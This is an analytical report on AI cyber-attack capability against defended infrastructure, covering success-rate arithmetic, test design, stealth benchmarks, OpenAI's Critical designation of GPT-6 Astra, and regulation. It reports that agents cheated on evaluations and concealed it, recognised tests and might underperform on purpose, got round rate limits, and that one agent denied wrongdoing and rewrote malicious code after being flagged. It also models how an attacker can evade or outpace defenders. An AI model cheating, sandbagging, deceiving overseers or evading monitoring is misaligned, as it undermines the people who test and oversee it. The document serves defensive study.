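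Retrying steps during an intrusion lowers an attacker's chance of finishing, because each try gives the team another chance to catch it. An attacker that needs two tries at every step gives the team 64 chances to catch it, and its chance of finishing falls to about 4% (0.95^64). But if the attacker can start again from outside each time the team throws it out, ten independent attempts at 19% each give it an 88% chance of finishing at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, because a team that has just removed an intruder will usually change passwords and close the route the intruder used.

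If the risks at different steps are related, the attacker may do much better than 19%. Suppose nobody is on duty half the time, so the chance of being caught is zero, and the rest of the time it is 10% at each step. The average is still 5%, but the attacker finishes about 52% of the time, nearly always when nobody is on duty. A small utility with no night shift may be closer to this case than to the first.

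Learning can help either side. If an agent works out after ten steps which actions set off alarms, and cuts its risk of being caught from 5% to 1% on each remaining step, its chance of finishing rises from 19% to about 48%. The defender may also learn, by connecting minor alerts that meant little separately.

An attacker doesn't have to stay hidden for the whole attack if it can finish before the defenders act. In a passage Mathur quotes, AISI writes that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection and response. If an agent needs 15 hours, a team that notices the intrusion in the first hour but takes a day to act would be too late to stop it.

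### The same attack against many sites

A low success rate can still produce break-ins if an attacker tries enough places. Suppose an attack has a 3% chance of working at any one site, and the attacker tries 100 sites. The attacker would break into three sites on average, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 95% (1 − 0.97^100). An attack that is unreliable against any particular waterworks could therefore be dangerous to a country with hundreds of them.

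The 95% figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If all 100 sites use the same remote-access gateway, and there is a 3% chance that the attack works on it, the attacker gets into all of them or none. The average is still three sites, but the chance of at least one success is only 3%. The attacks on Minnesota's water systems, many of which used the same exposed ports, were closer to this pattern. Failed attempts can also make later ones less likely to succeed, since the first targets may share what they saw with the rest.

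The sites may also differ in how well they are protected. If three of the 100 have default passwords and the other 97 are beyond the attacker's abilities, the average success rate is again 3%, but the attacker will certainly get into those three and none of the others. A criminal campaign's overall success rate therefore can't show whether an AI system can break into defended infrastructure, unless investigators report separately on well-defended victims.

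### Which features of a test push the score up or down

Most tests differ from a real attack in several ways. The table sorts the main differences by how they are likely to distort a test score as an estimate of an outside attacker's chance of breaking into a defended site.

| Feature of the test | The score is probably | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Too high | A customer would have to get past refusals and misuse filters |
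| Start inside the network | Too high | The agent skips the break-in |
| No defenders, and no cost for setting off alarms | Too high | The agent can make noise and repeat failed attempts |
| Small token budget | Too low | Many agents would get further with more |
| Simple tooling or no internet access | Too low | An attacker could use better software and look things up |
| No human help | Too low | A skilled person could get the agent past a step where it is stuck |
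| Small, tidy network without users | Too high or too low | There is less to search, but there are fewer mistakes to exploit |

Some of these errors depend on who is attacking. Disabled safeguards make a score too high for someone using the released product, but not for a state that has stolen the model's weights. The lack of human help makes a score too low for a team of hackers who use AI, but it is not an error if the question is what an AI system can do on its own.

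The errors may not cancel out. A larger budget might let an agent complete a few more steps, while a good security team might stop it every time. To find out which effect is bigger, testers would have to change one feature at a time, and few published tests vary only the defenders.

The budget is also hard to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a model's score may stop rising because the testers limited its turns or time. They also found that splitting a budget among several separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as software engineering. An intrusion also takes place in a persistent environment, so ten short attempts may achieve less than one long one.

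### Whether agents stay quiet

The published tests suggest that AI agents are much better at breaking in than at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, while its scores on network attack and on finding and exploiting flaws both reached 100%. The tasks are short and self-contained, so 52% is not its chance of staying hidden through a whole intrusion. But the nearly unchanged score suggests that evasion has improved more slowly than the other skills.

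Telling an agent to be stealthy may not make it stealthy. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments with an automated defender, like those Alias Robotics reports, in which the attacking agent was told to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic. It still scanned ports, guessed passwords by brute force and tried stolen passwords on many accounts. The defender detected it easily and could respond. The paper cautions that its results probably overestimate how well such a defender would detect a realistic attacker. Success rates measured with such a noisy agent may therefore underestimate how often a quieter one would succeed.

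*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tests what agents do when nobody mentions stealth. Its 14 small hacking tasks are based on mistakes that agents had made in real security work, such as putting a stolen password in a file that the target could read. Each task could be solved carefully or recklessly. Across 771 runs of eight models, agents solved the task 68% of the time, but did so without a serious lapse only 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the second measure, at 54%. In one task, agents reached the goal in 70% of runs and left identifiable traces in all of those successful runs.

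A higher success rate did not mean more caution. GLM 5.2 solved 87% of its runs but was reckless in 36%, while Trinity Large Thinking solved 41% and was reckless in 6%. When a server began refusing GPT-5.6 Sol's requests because there were too many, the model looked for ways round the limit instead of slowing down. On a monitored network, such persistence could turn a minor alert into a serious one.

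These figures are only a rough guide to detection. The three AI models that judged the runs were also among the models tested, and no human experts checked their verdicts. The judges counted damage, such as deleting data, as well as noise. The set-up may have made caution harder, because it cut off any command after 30 seconds while some of the servers' limits required a 60-second wait. The instructions didn't ask for stealth or penalise its absence, so the study measures how the agents usually behave, not how stealthy they could be.

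An agent may respond to detection with further deception, as one did in AISI's accident in July. When a GitHub user flagged the agent's change to a software project as malicious, the agent denied doing anything wrong and replaced the malicious code with a new version, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Cheating and awareness of being tested

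An agent can also raise its score by cheating, which AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines as using a shortcut that the rules forbid or that the task was not meant to allow. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried it. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used an automated monitor to find these cases and regards the figures as minimums.

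An attempt to cheat doesn't necessarily spoil a result. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing scores, and say that as far as they know, no published result includes successful cheating, though they can't rule out a case they missed. On a range with ten runs, one undetected cheat would turn a true score of 2 in 10 into a reported 3 in 10. CAISI has found successful cheating in its own past tests, including models that looked up the answers to hacking challenges online.

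Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their visible reasoning. Testers therefore need a complete record of the model's actions, and someone has to decide which shortcuts a real attacker could also have taken. For example, a real attacker could go through a badly configured router, but could not break into the program that awards points, because it exists only in the test.

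A model may also behave differently if it realises it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running in an isolated environment, had identified both the institute and one of the agent's human operators, despite some initial precautions. An agent with that information could guess that it was in a test. It might then do worse on purpose, attack more freely because it assumes nobody can be harmed, or make no effort to hide because it assumes nobody is really watching. It is therefore hard to predict whether a test will overstate or understate how well the agent would do against a real site.

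The July accident shows that agents can also be confused about whether a target is real. iTnews reports that the agent concluded in its written reasoning that GitHub was probably real, yet it apparently treated the developers there as part of the exercise. Testers can't assume that an agent will act in a range as it would against a real company, or that it will treat a real company as real.

### A test that would settle more

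A more decisive test would start the agent outside the network, with no accounts and no list of internal addresses. People on the network would answer email, so the agent could try to deceive them. The network would include office systems and a control network with real controllers, operators' screens and a separate safety system. The agent would succeed only if it caused a physical effect the testers had named in advance, such as stopping a pump for an hour.

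A working security team would monitor the network around the clock, with the authority to disconnect machines. The team should not know when an attack will start, and some shifts should have none, because people who know when to expect an attack will be unusually alert. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) offers part of a method. Its AI defender starts 30 minutes before the attacker, and the researchers record the time from the attacker's first visible action to the first detection, as well as what gave the attacker away. Testers should also record the time until the team stops the attack, which matters more to a plant than the time to the first alert.

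Ordinary activity on the network matters as much as the attack, because almost any activity is suspicious on a network with no users, so a defending team there would look better than it is. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes tests of automated defenders in which only some runs included simulated users. The researchers also removed machines at random before a run and varied the attacker's strategy. Human operators were the best at avoiding false alarms, which kept the overall burden of defence low.

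Testers should run the same agent on the same network with and without a security team defending it. The difference between the two success rates would show how much the defenders contributed, which comparing separate published tests cannot do. An experienced human team should attack the network too. If the humans also failed every time, the AI system's failure would show that the site was strong and would be weaker evidence about the AI system.

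Testers should publish the number of runs and the rule for stopping before the first run starts. If they stop after a lucky streak, they will report too high a success rate. AISI has released a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops once they are precise or stable enough. A rule like that could avoid wasted runs. Testers would also have to decide beforehand which faults make a run invalid, and publish the invalid runs with the others.

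Independent referees should hold the records and decide whether the agent cheated, a human helped it, or the security team broke the rules. They should have no stake in the model or in any product defending the network.

Such a test would be expensive, mainly because of staffing. Thirty runs of 15 hours each would need 450 hours of monitoring, plus the quiet shifts. Ghanem suggested that few good ranges exist partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real systems, which he thought was probably the right use of their time.

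Thirty runs would also be more informative if they were on 30 different networks. If an agent succeeded on 27 of them, the confidence interval would be about 73% to 98%, which would be strong evidence of reliability against sites like those in the test. If it failed on all 30, its true success rate could still be as high as 12%, which would mean about 12 break-ins if someone attacked 100 such sites.

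## How policy decisions depend on the answer

Some decisions need stronger evidence than others. A water company can decide whether to take its controllers off the internet without knowing if an AI system can reliably break into defended plants. A plausible risk is enough, because disconnecting them also keeps out human attackers.

| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to know |
|---|---|
| Closing exposed connections, patching, dividing networks, monitoring | That some capable attacker might plausibly get in |
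| Limiting who can use a model | What the model can do with its safeguards off, and how well the safeguards work |
| Pricing insurance | How often attacks succeed, and how many customers one attack could hit |
| Relying on an AI attack in war, or on the threat of one | How predictable the effect is on a particular target |

### Measures that a plausible risk justifies

A protective measure is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent. Suppose a utility can close an exposed remote connection for $20,000, and this halves the chance of a $2 million outage. The utility should close it if the original chance was above 2% (20,000 ÷ (0.5 × 2,000,000)). The figures are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on who the attacker is. Closing the open ports in Braham would have helped whether or not the attackers used AI.

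The NCSC based its December 2026 advice on this. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reports. The agency's own 2025 assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027 is a good example. In it, the NCSC thought it highly likely that AI tools would enable more attackers to break into networks, and that forecast has held up well. But the agency also considered a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber-attack" unlikely before 2027, according to ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*. No public case has contradicted that second forecast so far. After the Zero Energy results, though, organisations can't use it as a reason to prepare only for attacks led by people.

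Haigh advises fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, but many plants can't do that, because installing a patch may mean stopping the process. His advice on systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor suits these plants better. He says organisations should replace such systems or take them offline, and until then assume someone may already have compromised them. For a waterworks, taking a controller offline can mean disconnecting it from the internet while the pump keeps running. Haigh also wants organisations to be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services going, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

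Other authorities have given similar advice. In an open letter to business leaders, the British government urged boards to take responsibility for cybersecurity and to use Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic protections, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, advises network defenders that effective security controls remain the best defence as AI models find more software flaws.

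Some measures take years to put in place. In June 2025 the US grid regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, approved a standard requiring larger operators to monitor traffic inside their control networks. It gave them about three years to comply at control centres and about five at other sites. Human intruders had already got past networks' outer defences, which was enough to justify the standard without proof of autonomous AI attacks. If the regulator had waited until December 2026 for such proof, the deadline for the last sites would have fallen in the early 2030s.

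The US Department of Energy says operators can also use Stormbreaker, its AI testbed, to measure for themselves how well a model could help defend or attack their systems. Testers can either change a single component, such as the model's tools or instructions, and measure the difference, or make a scenario harder until the model fails. A utility could use the second method to compare protections before buying them, by checking which stop the model earliest.

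### OpenAI's Critical level

Limiting access to a model hurts customers, including defenders, so a developer needs evidence that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is rated High if, for example, it automates complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development if the model is Critical.

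A model reaches the Critical level if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems in real use, with no human help. It also reaches that level if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given just "a high level desired goal".

Neither condition requires an attack on infrastructure. A model can meet the first in a laboratory by producing working exploits, without using them on anyone. To meet the second, it has to carry out an attack, but the target could be a hardened simulated network. The framework mentions industrial systems only to explain why the capability would be dangerous. It doesn't set a success rate or require a security team to be watching, so a model could be correctly rated Critical and still be unreliable against a well-defended waterworks.

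The framework's closest match to an autonomous attack on a real organisation is the Long-range Autonomy category. It covers a model that can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and deceive people where necessary. In the 2025 text, the category was a subject for further research and had no High or Critical threshold of its own.

### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

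OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This closely follows the first condition, so the designation seems to rest on exploit development.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most direct evidence, two tests on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task). The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

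- Astra found several unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into an attack that ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The first success took 29 hours, but experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.
- It also found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. An attacker would need access to the machine before using this exploit.

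The automated tests give more mixed support for the designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of the test's known browser flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws.

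Another test, SRE-Bench, may be more relevant to industrial equipment, because the model has to work out how programs, including firmware, function without their source code. An attacker studying a controller would often be in the same position, since manufacturers rarely publish the code. Given four tries at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. But the test measures understanding of a program, and controlling a plant takes much more.

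There is some evidence against the designation. Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The first condition is also demanding, and it is a matter of judgement whether a browser, an operating system and the products Astra broke in Irregular's tests amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which seems right for a decision about who may use a model. If the company had waited until the model could beat the best-protected products, it would have released a model that could already break into many others.

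OpenAI listed disrupting industrial control systems as one of three catastrophic scenarios its safeguards had to address. For each scenario, it considered whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needed. This is the right question for a release decision, because a model that helps a human team attack a plant could do as much harm as one that works alone. It is also much easier to answer than whether the model could reliably complete the attack by itself.

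### Restrictions before the evidence was complete

OpenAI began restricting Astra before it was sure of the model's abilities. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI made the formal designation 25 days later.

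A stronger rule in the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI says its new safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. The company was therefore judging its own compliance with a rule it had written and was revising.

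Some of the safeguards can at least be measured. OpenAI tested Astra with requests meant to trick it into helping with attacks, and it refused 91.5% of them, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have had to get past separate misuse filters. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and planned to give defenders wider access later.

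OpenAI also rated both models in its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on a set of recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). No model solved the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi writes that it is safe to assume future versions will always recognise a test unless OpenAI changes course. If he is right, thresholds based on test scores will become harder to apply, because a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. Under the 2025 framework, which partly addresses this problem, OpenAI should respond to possible underperformance by finding a test method that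 overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

### Other developers' rules and the new laws

Other developers' policies and the new laws on advanced AI use different tests of what counts as dangerous.

| Rule | Cyber capability or risk covered | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2024 version) | Automated or greatly improved destructive attacks | Further study, with no fixed threshold |
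| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025 version) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Stronger security and a review of safeguards before release |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic harm, including from a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
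| New York, RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Similar to California's | Similar duties, with faster reporting |

None of these rules requires anyone to show that a model has attacked infrastructure before the developer's duties begin. The EU code mentions infrastructure most directly, listing it among the possible targets of attacks that developers must assess. It covers models that make attacks much easier for people as well as models that automate them. An early version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024, had a separate level for each. One covered fully automated attacks on poorly protected organisations, and the other covered helping an amateur carry out a severe attack, such as disrupting national infrastructure.

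California's law comes closest to the autonomy condition, since it refers to cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the risk must also be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine, which lasted hours, would probably not have met either standard.

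The two state laws mainly require transparency. Neither prohibits releasing a model that reaches a particular cyber score, so developers' own policies still largely determine when a release is delayed or restricted. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices match California's law and the EU code. The company says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

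### How much time a restricted release buys

Restricting a private model works only until a comparable open-weight model appears. Haigh expects one comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security. He cites a delay of four to six months, which would end between January and March 2027 if counted from Astra's release in September 2026.

That date could easily be wrong. AISI's July estimate for long attacks, which are closer to a real intrusion than narrow tasks are, was seven months. That would put a comparable open model in April 2027. Chinese and American developers could also stop publishing their strongest models' weights.

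The estimate means that a restriction on Astra may protect utilities for about half a year. In that time a utility can change default passwords, disconnect exposed controllers and practise restoring its backups, but it can't replace its controllers, which often stay in service for well over a decade. Regulators who rely on release restrictions to protect old equipment therefore need a plan for what operators will do during the delay.

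Publishing a model's weights is also harder to reverse than restricting a private model. A developer can loosen a filter if defenders complain, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. It would therefore make sense to require less evidence of danger before withholding weights than before closing a private service.

### Decisions that need a reliable effect

Insurers have to estimate how often attacks succeed and how likely the losses are to occur together. Suppose an insurer covers 100 small utilities for $10 million each, and each has a 3% chance of a total loss in a year. The expected loss is $30 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will rarely have to pay for more than seven or eight utilities in a year. If all 100 use the same remote-access gateway, the expected loss is still $30 million, but there is a 3% chance of a $1 billion bill. The insurer can learn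 almost nothing about either case from a score of 12 out of 12 on one simulated network. It would probably learn more from a survey of which utilities share equipment.

A military planner needs to know what an attack will do at a particular site and time. Bahrami and colleagues make this point about cyber weapons in general. An AI agent's effects are even harder to predict because it may take a different route on each attempt, so two successful runs can have different side effects. For example, an agent told to shut down a substation might cut a hospital's power on one route but not on another.

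Deterrence depends on what the other side believes. A government may be able to deter an enemy with an AI system that works only half the time, if the enemy believes it works or won't risk finding out. But a government that publicly exaggerates what its system can do risks having to prove the claim in a crisis. Its opponents may also respond by disconnecting their control networks from outside networks, which would make the system less useful.

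### The cost of claiming too much

Exaggerated claims about AI can lead utilities to misspend money. Managers who believe that AI can defeat any defence may buy an expensive automated product and leave a controller on the internet with its default password, or they may decide that basic protections are pointless. Haigh argues against that conclusion, saying that the tools and standards that can protect Britain from both conventional and AI-powered attacks already exist, and that only the urgency of using them is new.

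Organisations also lose credibility when they claim more than the published evidence supports, as Anthropic did when Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers criticised its 2025 account of a mostly automated spying campaign. A government that announces an "AI-enabled" attack without saying what the AI did invites similar distrust, and people may then ignore a later warning that has better evidence. But a defender who concluded from the criticism of Anthropic that agents could not carry out long attacks would have been wrong within a year.

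Overestimating a model's danger can hurt defenders too. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter limits on GPT-6.2 block some legitimate vulnerability research, and that the models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. OpenAI considers this tradeoff necessary to prevent misuse. Whether it is justified depends partly on how many attackers the limits stop, and the company has not published that figure.

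### The cost of waiting for proof

Haigh and OpenAI have both argued for acting before the evidence is complete. OpenAI restricted Astra when it could no longer rule out the Critical level. Haigh gave his advice while cautioning against reading too much into Zero Energy. His position is consistent, because the case for basic protections doesn't depend on proof that AI can reliably break into hardened organisations.

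The main argument for acting early is that forecasts of AI capability have been too low. After models solved Zero Energy, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted by Engadget). A utility that times its spending by such forecasts may start too late. If it needs three years to separate its office and control networks, and begins only after the first documented autonomous attack, attackers will have three years to repeat that attack.

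Operators could start with measures that would stop criminals and foreign states as well as autonomous AI systems, since criminals and foreign states have already shut down water plants. They could leave specialised defences until tests show that they work against strong models. A sceptic could reply that somebody can always describe a worse attack, and that a small utility can't pay to prevent all of them. This is a good objection to expensive measures that would only stop an autonomous AI system, but it doesn't apply to measures that also stop other attackers.

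The political response in Britain has gone beyond basic protections. Andy Burnham received AISI's findings before he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A legal limit on what developers may build or release would need stronger support than advice about passwords does, because a mistaken limit would do more harm. Evidence about what models can do would support such a limit better than a recent attack whose methods the government has not explained.

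### What incident reports would have to record

Current reporting rules would not settle whether AI can reliably break into defended infrastructure. Under the EU code, developers have two days to report that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An outage that staff fix the same day, as in Braham, might not qualify. California gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York will give them 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027. Both states' definitions of a reportable incident focus on catastrophic harm and loss of control. A failed attempt to log in to a water utility's gateway, as at Monterrey, would probably fall outside all three sets of rules.

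A 2022 US law directs CISA to require infrastructure operators to report substantial incidents within 72 hours. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in 2025, would require a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. Those deadlines suit emergency response, but investigators can take months to learn what an AI system did. Operators would have to update their reports after the investigation, and the reporting form should let them answer "unknown" rather than guess.

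To be useful, a report would need to include:

- how the attacker got in, and whether it already had a password, an account or a supplier's access;
- which model and attack software it used, and how investigators know;
- each known human decision after the attack began, with the time;
- which protections were running and whether anyone was on duty;
- when the defenders first saw an alert, when they responded and when they removed the attacker;
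- the furthest system the attacker reached, and whether it could only read data or could also send commands;
- whether the attacker stopped the process or staff shut it down as a precaution.

The operator and the developer each have only part of this information. A government office could give their reports the same case number and compare the times of the commands with the times of their effects. The office would need strict confidentiality rules, because the combined record would show other attackers how to repeat the intrusion. If the attacker used an open-weight model, there may be no developer's report to compare.

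Even if every successful attack were reported, the reports would not give a success rate, because they would leave out the failures. Asking every utility to report every failed login would produce far too many reports to read. A better method would be to choose a random sample of sites, grade their defences in advance, install the same monitoring at each and count every serious attempt for a year. The results could be reported separately for poorly protected and well-defended sites. If the well-defended sites recorded 300 independent attempts by AI agents and none reached the control system, the true success rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below about 1% (at 95% confidence). The count would have to start again as stronger models became available.
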